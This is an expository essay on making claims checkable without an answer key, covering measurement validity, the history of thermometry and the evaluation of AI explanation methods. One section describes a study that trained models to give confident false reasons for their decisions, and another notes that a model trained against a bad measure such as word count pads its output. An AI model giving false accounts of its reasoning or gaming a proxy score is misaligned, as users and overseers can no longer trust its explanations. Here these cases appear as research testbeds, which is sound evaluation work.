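# Checkable research without an answer key: measuring explanation quality, human preference and other contested qualities

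## What exact checking provides and what is missing without an answer key

A claim is checkable when a stranger can test it by a stated procedure that could have shown it false. The clearest cases are in mathematics and programming. Proof assistants such as Lean check a formal proof line by line and accept or reject it. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the correct one. Ground truth is the correct answer against which a checker compares a measurement or claim, and an answer key is a stored set of such answers.

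Much research concerns qualities that have no answer key. Developers of AI systems want to know whether an explanation of a model's decision is good, or which of two replies people prefer. Psychologists, doctors and economists have the same problem with intelligence, pain and the cost of living. Researchers can still check claims about such qualities. They can define the quality more tightly, try a method on cases where they planted the answer themselves, study people under controlled conditions, commit to an analysis before they see the data, and invite rivals to attack the result. None of this amounts to a proof, and every step requires a judgment that no procedure can make for them. How far they can get depends on what else is missing when there is no answer key.

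### Two claims and what a stranger can do with them

Anyone with the program, the test lists and a computer can check the claim "this program sorts every list in the test set". They run the program on each list and check that no item in the output is greater than the one after it, and that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The second check is needed because a program that always returned an empty list would pass the first. A single failure refutes the claim. If every list passes both checks, the claim is true, and anyone who repeats the test will get the same result.

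The claim is also modest, because a program that sorts every list in the test set may still fail on others. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs and never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on that remark, points out that he overstated it, because tests do establish the absence of bugs for the inputs tried, and a tester can try every input if a function has only finitely many. TimSort, the default sorting algorithm in Java, Android and Python, runs on billions of devices, and many testers could have truthfully reported that it sorted every list they gave it. But it had a bug, which Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer found through theoretical analysis after they tried and failed to prove the algorithm correct with a verification tool called KeY.

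A stranger cannot check the claim "explanation method B is better than method A" as worded, though it may well be true in some sense its author had in mind. An explanation method explains a model's output to a person, for instance by highlighting the words in a loan application that counted most towards a refusal. The stranger could show pairs of explanations to ten colleagues and count votes, delete the highlighted words and see whether the model changes its decision, or test whether people who have read B's explanations correctly predict the model's next decision more often than people who have read A's. These tests could easily give different results, and the defender of method B could dismiss any unwelcome result by saying that "better" meant something else.

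### Four things that usually come together

The sorting test gives the stranger a fixed procedure, produces agreement between checkers, and has a real chance of showing that the claim is false. It also checks the very property claimed, because "sorted" means in order, with nothing lost or added. In mathematics and programming, these four features occur together, so it is easy to miss that they are separate.

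A strict test can still be impossible to fail. If every list in the test set were already in order, a sorting program that did nothing would pass. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing addresses the same problem in statistics, where a good result is weak evidence if it would have turned up anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* uses the example of a treatment. The data support the treatment if, had it been ineffective, the researchers would very probably have seen data that agreed better with no effect.

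A procedure can meet all of these conditions and still fail to measure the intended property. Suppose a team predicts that B will score higher than A on explanation quality, scores quality by counting words, and finds that B's explanations average 140 words and A's 90. Once the team has decided how to treat hyphens and numerals, the procedure is fixed and every checker gets the same count. The prediction could have failed, since B's explanations could have been shorter. But the count measures only length, so repeating an explanation's last sentence would raise the score while making the explanation worse.

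Measurement has a standard vocabulary for this. An instrument is whatever turns observations into scores: a formula, a questionnaire, a human rater, a model. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how far the instrument measures the quality it is said to measure. Word count is about as reliable as an instrument can be, and as a measure of explanation quality it has next to no validity on its face. The team might answer that longer explanations do tend to be better in their collection. That could be so, and it would make word count a proxy measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. But to show it, the team would need some other handle on quality, and that is the thing they lacked. (Researchers have several kinds of evidence for validity to draw on, all of which start from a definition of the quality.)

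Temperature measurement once lacked an answer key too. A thermometer relates an unobservable quantity to the length of a column of fluid or gas, on the assumption that length is some function of temperature. Testing which function it is would require a thermometer already known to be right. Mercury, air and water thermometers give different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water, so the three substances cannot all expand linearly with temperature. According to the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, investigators addressed the problem by comparing how well thermometers of each type agreed with one another, and air thermometers agreed best. This gave them at best a reliable instrument, without showing that it tracked the one true temperature. Temperature is hardly a contested quality today, so lacking an answer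 key at the start need not be fatal. But agreement between instruments was what investigators could establish first, and the same is usually true for researchers studying newer qualities.

### Objectivity as rule-following and as openness to criticism

The word "objective" has more than one meaning, and rules help achieve objectivity in only one of those senses. This matters because people tend to call the sorting claim objective and the explanation claim subjective, and to conclude that a stricter rule would fix the explanation claim.

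*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces what it calls mechanical objectivity to the mid-nineteenth century, using scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that taught anatomists or botanists what a typical specimen looks like. Atlas makers of the later nineteenth century came to see their own judgement as a temptation. To restrain it, they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, which could not favour a theory or get tired. But they still had to choose which objects would represent the field and from which viewpoint to show them. Earlier atlas makers had regarded that choice as central to their job, but according to Daston and Galison, it became a source of anxiety and denial for their successors.

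The historian Theodore Porter found the same ideal in administration. His book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) treats quantitative objectivity as a kind of standardisation, in which rules serve, in Porter's summary, "to confine and tame the personal and subjective". Part of the appeal is moral. In an interview for Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, he connects rule-bound analysis with a form of democratic order in which nobody gets special treatment. Rules are also a defence for officials who lack the standing to have their judgement trusted, so they rely on procedures that anyone can inspect. A researcher with a claim about explanation quality is in much the same position, because strangers have no particular reason to trust the researcher's judgement.

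*Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes passages from Porter about nineteenth-century British actuaries who opposed proposals for uniform state rules of calculation. They argued that a sound company depended on judgement and discretion, and that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". One of them, Charles Ansell, feared that the post of government actuary would go to a brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business. The actuaries had their own standing to protect, but they were right about uniform errors, because when every office applies the same mistaken rule, the offices all agree and checking for agreement can't reveal the mistake.

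So a rule still depends on judgement, but people make that judgement earlier, when they design the rule. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic instead of politically negotiated. But the index assumes that if a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another, that bundle is better for her, an assumption the philosopher Julian Reiss regards as ethically charged. Clerks who apply the index need not make this judgement because its designers already made it. Likewise, the team that counts words used its judgement when it chose to count them.

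That decision is open to criticism, and some philosophers think criticism is what makes science objective. Karl Popper held that scientific statements are objective because different people can test them. The philosopher Helen Longino goes further in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996). She argues that what data are evidence for depends on background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses. Exchange between scientists with different points of view keeps these assumptions from being merely personal, provided four conditions are met. There must be public forums for criticism. The community must take criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time. It must have public standards that make a criticism relevant. And intellectual authority must be equal, meaning that consensus may not come from power or from shutting out dissenters, though Longino adds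 that this does not give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training.

How much this helps is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of who the condition of equal authority is meant to apply to, and says there is no guarantee that a more democratic science arrives at more reliable theories. A community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong. But criticism can address the word-counters' mistake, because a critic can ask why they chose length, and a forum with some standards obliges the team to answer. A researcher without an answer key needs rules as well as criticism, since a critic can attack a stated procedure far more easily than an impression.

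### Four ways to be without an answer key

What a researcher should do next depends on why the key is missing.

Sometimes a right answer exists but takes a lot of work or money to find. Each factual statement in a long essay is right or wrong, but checking them all can take longer than writing the essay. More money and labour help directly in such cases. A checker can verify a random sample of the statements to estimate the error rate, or someone can check them all once and store the results as an answer key.

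Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but it takes years to learn whether it benefits a population. The value of a research idea can also take years to learn. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument among AI researchers that even peer review often fails to tell how much an idea will matter, and that this becomes clear only with time. More work now would not produce the answer much sooner, but researchers can record predictions and score them once the answer is known.

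In other cases, human responses determine whether a claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a day in Durham, in the north of England, that the average local calls really hot and the average Mexican calls very cold, though both accept that it was 21°C. A thermometer can settle what the temperature was, but not how the day felt to either of them. A claim about which reply users prefer is like a claim about how the day felt. It is true or false once it specifies the users and the conditions, and a study can still get it wrong by asking the wrong people or asking them badly.

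People also sometimes dispute what would count as true. National income figures rank a country as richer if more of its goods and services are sold in markets, even if government or households elsewhere provide the same things. Two economists can agree on every good and service in both countries and still disagree about which is richer, and more data won't settle the disagreement. If each economist states a definition, others can check which country is richer by that definition and argue about whether it is the right one to use.

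Most claims worth making combine several questions that have to be settled in different ways. For example, the claim that explanation method B is "better" can hide four of them. Whether the words B highlights really drove the model's decision is a matter of fact, though it may take a lot of work to check. Whether a hospital that uses B makes fewer mistakes over five years is also a matter of fact, but the answer takes years to arrive. Whether B is clear depends on its readers, and reasonable people differ on how to trade clarity against accuracy. Much of the practical gain comes from splitting such a claim into its parts and testing them separately.

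### When human judgement errs in one direction

When the truth is expensive to establish or arrives late, researchers usually use human judgement instead, averaging over many raters to cancel out mistakes. A rater's score can be written as T + b + e, where T is the true quality, b is an error that all raters share and e is the rater's own independent error, which averages zero. As the number of raters grows, the average of the e terms approaches zero, so the average score approaches T + b, which still contains the shared error.

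Suppose the true quality is 5 on a ten-point scale and all raters share an upward bias of 1 point, perhaps because they mistake fluent prose for insight. If their individual errors have a standard deviation of 2, a hundred raters will average about 6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6 to 6.4, which excludes the true value. Ten thousand raters would narrow the interval to about 5.96 to 6.04 and make the wrong answer look certain.

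Longino wants her conditions to prevent something close to this, namely that a set of assumptions dominates merely because it is common or because nobody notices it. That is a philosophical argument about communities, and it does not show how often raters lean together or by how much. It does suggest that raters who differ from one another in background are worth more than the same number of similar ones. Where the truth consists in human responses, by contrast, the problem changes shape: if everyone in the relevant population prefers fluent prose, that preference is part of the answer and there is no b to remove. A researcher therefore has to say whether the raters are standing in for a fact or are themselves the fact. (The difference matters a good deal in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers train systems on human judgements.)

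### Why the difference matters for AI

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives one account of what rides on all this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku. For others the two take about the same effort, as with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, and for a few, the essay and the diet among them, checking is the harder part. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability into five conditions:

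- everyone agrees what good solutions are;
- a checker can verify a given solution in a few seconds;
- a checker can verify many solutions at the same time;
- the verification tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible, which he calls low noise;
- it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. When scoring is quick and accurate, the model can make many such shifts. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that in effect guesses and checks on a large scale to solve problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) reports the same pattern in agentic systems, which can alternate between generating and verifying until the result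 is satisfactory. It reports fast progress in coding, mathematics and web search, where software can repeatedly do at least part of the checking.

Wei's law is a generalisation from experience, and "proportional" should not be read too literally, because verifiability has no unit of measurement. His main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and have so far been solved. He also observes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so his evidence includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. His conditions also require more than checkability. For example, a ten-year diet trial can be perfectly checkable but nearly useless as a training signal.

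Word count fails only the low-noise condition, which is the one that concerns validity. A word counter is instant, runs on a million explanations at once and ranks them all, but a model trained against it would produce very long explanations. Wei remarks that virtually anything measurable can be optimised, and that includes bad measures. Developers have a strong temptation to use a bad measure because evaluations of hard-to-verify tasks are notoriously difficult to build, as *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes, and running them at scale means accepting compromises such as an imperfect language model as the judge.

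## Defining the quality to be measured

The team that counted words never defined "explanation quality", so its critics could only say that length seemed the wrong thing to count. Two people who disagree about whether method B explains better than method A may mean different things by "better", or they may mean the same thing and disagree about how well someone measured it.

Social scientists who study ideology, democracy or media bias have had this problem for over fifty years. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts Robert Adcock and David Collier's 2001 framework from political science to the evaluation of generative AI.

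### From a loose idea to a number

The framework has four levels. Researchers start from a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term. They narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that says what they would observe and how the observations combine into a score. They build instruments that follow the definition and use them to obtain measurements. Then they question the results and often revise the definition or the instrument.

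Suppose a team wants to measure how much demeaning text about social groups a language model produces, which is Wallach and colleagues' running example. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeans". The team might settle on women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and define demeaning text by linguistic patterns such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The amount in a reply is then the number of times these patterns occur. The team can decide all this before it chooses the instrument, which consists of the people who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers), their written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts.

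Suppose a critic points out that the list leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". That is a dispute about the definition, and counting the listed patterns more carefully won't settle it. If the critic instead finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total, the code needs fixing but the definition can stand. Writing the definition down also lets more people take part in the argument, because a person with a disability can object to a list of patterns without reading a classifier's source code.

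Developers of AI benchmarks often build a test before defining precisely what it should measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, come with only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may well have reached different answers. This makes it hard to say what the tests' scores measure.

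### Three qualities inside "explanation quality"

The background concept of explanation quality includes accuracy, clarity, brevity, persuasiveness and practical help. At least three qualities need separate definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps particular people with a stated task. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often fail to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility or don't say which one they are testing.

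For the loan model, whose explanations highlight words in an application, the claim that B is better than A could become any of these:

- **Faithfulness:** over 500 refused applications, deleting the five words that B highlights lowers the model's refusal score by more, on average, than deleting the five that A highlights.
- **Plausibility:** loan officers who see both explanations side by side, without knowing which method produced which, choose B's as the more convincing in more than half of the pairs.
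- **Usefulness:** officers who see B's explanations catch a larger share of the model's wrong decisions than officers who see A's.

Each claim could be false while the other two are true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an extreme, imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 applications right. An officer who accepts the decisions with highlighted content words and rechecks the rest will find all 20 errors. The explanations are therefore extremely useful, but they are completely unfaithful because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Real systems won't show such a perfect pattern, but any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance in the same way.

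An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a quirk in the training data has led the model to reject applications that contain a double space, an explanation that highlights the double space is faithful. Most loan officers would think it absurd, but an engineer trying to repair the model would find it very useful.

Which quality matters most depends on what people do with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could get.

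Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers shouldn't use people's ratings of explanations to measure faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. This rules out the most obvious study, asking experts to score explanations for accuracy. It leaves tests on the model itself, such as deleting words from its input, and tests on models whose mechanism the researchers already know. Because any explanation is an approximation, someone will always find a case where a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. That is a reason to compare B with A instead of declaring B "faithful".

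### Two tests of faithfulness that disagree

Replacing "quality" with "faithfulness" helps, but researchers can still disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published criteria in a common form with three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which a researcher runs the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour on each input. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually their mean. They proved that, among three of the criteria, any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

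Two of the three are simple enough to calculate by hand. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the highlighted words are deleted, so a larger fall is better. Suppose an application has four words and the model gives the full application a refusal score of 20. One explanation highlights words 2 and 3, and another highlights words 3 and 4.

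| Highlighted words | Score with only these words | Fall (smaller is better) | Score without these words | Fall (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 19 |

The explanation that highlights words 2 and 3 is more faithful by sufficiency, but the one that highlights words 3 and 4 is more faithful by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. Words 2 and 3 support a refusal slightly better on their own than words 3 and 4 do. But removing 2 and 3 leaves words 1 and 4, which still support a refusal much better than words 1 and 2, the pair left after removing 3 and 4.

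The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each word a number, and it measures how far those numbers are from the observed changes in score. In the version used for the proof, the researcher deletes one word at a time and averages the squared errors. Deleting words 1 to 4 singly lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an explanation that assigns exactly those numbers has a perfect infidelity of zero. Its top two words are 1 and 2. Keeping only those words gives a score of 1, a fall of 19, and deleting them gives a score of 6, a fall of 14. The explanation with the best infidelity therefore ranks last on both of the other criteria.

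Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such disagreement. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share an incomplete idea and fill it in differently, or agree on exactly what to measure but differ in how accurately they measure it. They argue that the criteria they studied are based on the same incomplete idea. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a set of highlighted words doesn't specify a claim. It could mean "the decision depends on these words" or "these words would be enough for the decision". Comprehensiveness suits the first reading and sufficiency suits the second.

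The argument is persuasive for explanations that highlight words or attach numbers to them, the only kinds it covers. But the evidence that everyone shares one underlying idea of faithfulness is weaker than it looks, because the common form only admits criteria that judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a rival idea, and their criterion would not fit that form.

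The setting can sometimes determine which reading to use. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, which divide a difference in score among the factors that jointly produced it. Here, the difference is between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the approval line, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The official guidance supports this choice, since one of its examples compares applicants with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

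It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove the full 4, and if that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking gives neither any weight. The law's purposes narrow the choice of method but don't settle it, so whoever designs the notice has to justify the method they choose.

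### Kinds of evidence about an instrument

After defining a quality, researchers need to check whether their instrument measures what the definition describes. The instrument might be a ten-question survey that asks loan officers how much an explanation helped them spot the model's mistakes. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for this check, and each can count against the instrument.

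| Evidence | Question | A result that would count against the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look reasonable to people who know the subject? | Officers point out that they usually learn of a mistake months later, so they can't answer the questions. |
| Content | Does it cover everything in the definition and nothing else? | The definition includes wrongful approvals, but all ten questions are about refusals. |
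| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same thing? | Scores hardly correlate with the share of planted mistakes that officers catch in a test. |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Scores follow the length of the explanation almost exactly. |
| Predictive | Does it predict outside events that it should predict? | Branches with high scores have to reverse as many decisions the next year as branches with low scores. |
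| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what people already know about the quality? | Explanations in a language the officers barely read score as well as those in their own. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers write more reassuring explanations to raise their scores, and officers stop checking decisions. |

Face evidence is the weakest of these because it consists of opinions about appearances, but it takes little effort to collect and reveals embarrassing mistakes early. Discriminant evidence needs care because related qualities should overlap somewhat. Text that demeans a group is often hostile as well, so Wallach and colleagues would worry if a measure of demeaning text matched a measure of hostility very closely, or if the two were unrelated. Consequential evidence differs from the rest because it concerns the effects of using a measure. A survey can measure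 usefulness well and still do harm when managers tie bonuses to it. But if developers learn to raise the scores without helping anyone, the survey also stops measuring usefulness.

If the survey fails to predict reversed decisions, the problem may be its questions or the definition of usefulness. A second instrument built on the same definition helps to tell these apart. If it does predict reversals, the survey's questions are probably at fault. No fixed amount of evidence makes an instrument valid. Wallach and colleagues ask for more evidence when the stakes are higher, and for a new check whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

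Few researchers collect this range of evidence. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of these papers, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of the tasks and stood in for survey respondents in the other three.

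For 29 of the 50 tasks, Desai and colleagues found that the concept was only named in a word or short phrase, with no attempt to define it. In one study, the researchers told the model to answer 1 if a post was offensive and 0 if not, but didn't explain what "offensive" covered. The coding scheme recorded how the prompt presented the concept, so a few of these papers may define it elsewhere. Other researchers have found that detailed definitions sometimes make a model's labels worse, so a longer prompt won't necessarily help. Desai and colleagues want the definition mainly so that researchers have something to validate against.

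Researchers reported no validation for 8 tasks. For the other 42, they relied heavily on convergent evidence (39 tasks according to the text, 38 according to a figure), and for 28 they used only one kind of evidence. The comparisons were often weak. For eight of the validated tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf text-analysis tool, and for six of those they hadn't checked whether the tool worked on their material. A language model that agrees with an unchecked tool may have the same faults as the tool. In another case, the human labels covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. These findings come from a small set of early papers in prestigious journals, and practice elsewhere may be better or worse.

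### How thermometers got validated without a true temperature

Validating an instrument with convergent evidence seems to require a second instrument that has already been validated, and that one must have required an earlier one. A sceptic could conclude that nobody can validate an instrument without already having the true values it is supposed to provide.

The sceptic's argument would also have ruled out thermometers, since nobody could test how mercury expands with temperature without a thermometer already known to be right. Thermometers filled with different liquids could disagree widely. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of that name, when a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C.

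In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers against a true temperature he had calculated. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points must give a temperature exactly halfway between them, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. That assumption was no better established than the thermometer he used it to validate, and in 1808 John Dalton argued that it was wrong.

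In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a less demanding test. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other when their maker varies something that shouldn't matter. He built mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one made with crystal read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. He then filled air thermometers to different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C. The mercury thermometers failed the test and the air thermometers passed, and Regnault needed almost no theory of heat to show this.

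The test assumes that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath differ by six degrees, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the true temperature. Agreement between thermometers proves much less than disagreement does. The NYU notes point out that Regnault never showed that air expands evenly with temperature, and that he could not have chosen between several types of thermometer if each had passed his test but they had disagreed with one another. There was also always another condition someone could have varied. In Granados Mateo's account, *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

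Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. Investigators begin with a standard they know is imperfect and use its results to correct it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, people first ordered things from hot to cold in crude and ambiguous ways, built instruments that roughly matched that ordering, and then used the instruments to make the idea of temperature more precise. Regnault's apparatus included a mercury thermometer, the type he had just discredited, but he used it only for a small amount of air in thin tubes, where its error could hardly affect the result. Some years before Regnault's tests, Claude Pouillet had used an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers to find the freezing point of mercury, and they all gave readings of about −40°C. Each instrument was open to doubt, but such different devices were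 unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

A team with a survey and no answer key can work in much the same way. It can vary what shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions, and check whether the scores change. It can also check whether different kinds of instruments, such as a survey and a test with planted mistakes, give consistent results, since two surveys with similar wording might share a fault. If the results show that its definition combined two different qualities, the team can change the definition and start again.

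### Where the comparison with temperature fails

*Heating up the measurement debate* (2016) argues that psychologists can learn from this history. They can, but several things that helped Regnault may be missing when the quality being measured is human.

The most serious assumption is that the quality has a single value. An explanation can be clear to an underwriter and unclear to an applicant, so their ratings can differ without either being wrong. Regnault could treat any disagreement between thermometers as a fault in the instruments, but a researcher who treats disagreement between people as error may average away real differences between them, including differences in what they value.

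It is also unclear whether such qualities have amounts. Michell (1997) argued in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* that anyone who claims to measure an attribute must show that it is a quantity and build procedures for estimating it. In his view, psychologists had adopted a definition of measurement that let them skip the first step. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that some statistical models of test answers do test the assumption that an attribute is a quantity, because the answers could fail to fit the model. A team can avoid part of the problem by making a weaker claim, such as "Officers chose B in 60% of pairs" instead of "B is twice as plausible as A". The weaker claim doesn't require a unit of plausibility.

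Thermometry could also draw on physics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tied temperature to a theory of heat engines, and experimenters could then correct gas thermometers against it. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova accepts that psychologists can in principle validate a questionnaire by checking its fit with theory and background knowledge. In practice, she finds, those who measure happiness and well-being often skip the theory and appeal to what respondents ordinarily believe about happiness, which reduces validation to a narrow technical exercise. Researchers who measure explanation quality have hardly any more theory to use.

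Some concepts may not fit on one scale. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call concepts "Ballung" when they have fuzzy edges and a meaning that shifts with context, such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme. They think such concepts need a table of indices, or different measures for different purposes, because a single number loses too much of the meaning. Explanation quality looks like one of these concepts. If a team averages faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness into one score, a method with false highlights can still score well if the highlights are convincing, and the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example could not tell.

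## Testing methods on cases with known answers

A team that has defined faithfulness still has no list of correct explanations to compare with method B's, but it can run three kinds of test that don't require anyone to judge how good an explanation is. In a known-answer test, the team builds a model that decides by a rule the team chose, then checks whether B finds the rule. In a negative control, it tries B on a model that has learned nothing, where a sound method should find nothing. In a consistency test, it checks whether any of B's outputs contradict one another.

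### Planting a rule and looking for it

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 language models to test whether interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, help predict the model's decisions.

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields like colour and horsepower. The researchers generated a random decision tree, which applies one to four tests to the fields to reach a yes or no. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 100,000 of the tree's decisions and kept the trained model only if it answered more than 95% of validation examples correctly. Training put the rule into the model's weights, so no method could simply copy it from the prompt.

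They also controlled the reasons the models give for their answers. They trained 240 models to give only an answer, 240 to add the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off", and 240 to add a confident false reason that names only fields the rule ignores. Anyone can learn a truthful model's rule from the reasons it gives, so an interpretability method tested on such a model may look successful while adding nothing to those reasons.

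To score a method, the researchers drew 100 new inputs for each model. They showed ten of them, with the model's decisions, to GPT-5.1, which wrote its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then used that guess to predict the model's decisions on the other 90 inputs, and the score was the share it predicted correctly. The researchers repeated this with one method's output added to the ten examples and changed nothing else. The average scores in the table have margins of error of about two points.

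| Added to the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with faithful explanations | Models with unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients (how much a small change to each field would shift the decision) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP (a refinement of gradients) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
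| Sparse autoencoder (splits the internal state into labelled features) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (maps which features influence which) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked better than any method. When they gave false reasons or none, the two gradient-based methods beat the ten examples alone by roughly 3 to 5 points, and no other method beat them by more than half a point. RelP was better at finding the fields that mattered than these scores suggest. For models that gave no explanation, it raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure that rewards naming the rule's fields and penalises naming others. But a decision tree four questions deep has 15 branching points, and ten examples are too few to determine where each one splits.

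The difficulty of such a test also affects what it can detect. On a one-question rule, models given no explanation scored 94.4% from the ten examples alone, which left little room for improvement. On four-question rules, every method scored between 56% and 61%, not far above guessing. Most of the difference between methods appeared on two- and three-question rules, where RelP led by more than six points.

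A pass shows that a method can find this sort of rule in this sort of model and, because of the baselines, that it added something to the examples. A failure shows that the method, used this way, added nothing, even though the rule was simple and the fields had names. Zhong and colleagues see this as a bad sign for harder, real cases. GPT-5.1 might have misread a useful output, so they also tested the methods' raw scores. The gradient scores separated the rule's fields from the rest fairly well, while the sparse autoencoder scores did no better than chance. The sparse autoencoders may have failed because they came ready-made from a collection for the original Gemma model and missed what the extra training added.

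### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. In 2018, researchers often judged these maps by how they looked, so a map that neatly outlined the bird in a photograph seemed right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depended on the model at all.

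"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that highlight which parts of an image influence a classifier's output. It compared maps from a trained classifier with maps made as the classifier's weights were replaced with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed as the network lost what it had learned. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not change, even when every weight was random. The same two methods failed again in a second test, which shuffled the training labels so that the network could only memorise them. An edge detector, which traces outlines and uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

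The loan team could run this test in an afternoon. If B still highlights "bankruptcy" and "default" in an application after the team randomises the model's weights, the highlights come from the words and give no information about the model, though loan officers would probably still find them convincing.

Passing the test establishes very little. A method that used a model's weights only to choose words arbitrarily would highlight different words for every model, so it would always pass. A failure is more informative, but whether a method fails depends on the images and on how the researcher compares the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the bird was still visible in the maps produced by the integrated gradients method. The correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when they ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost at once when they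 included them.

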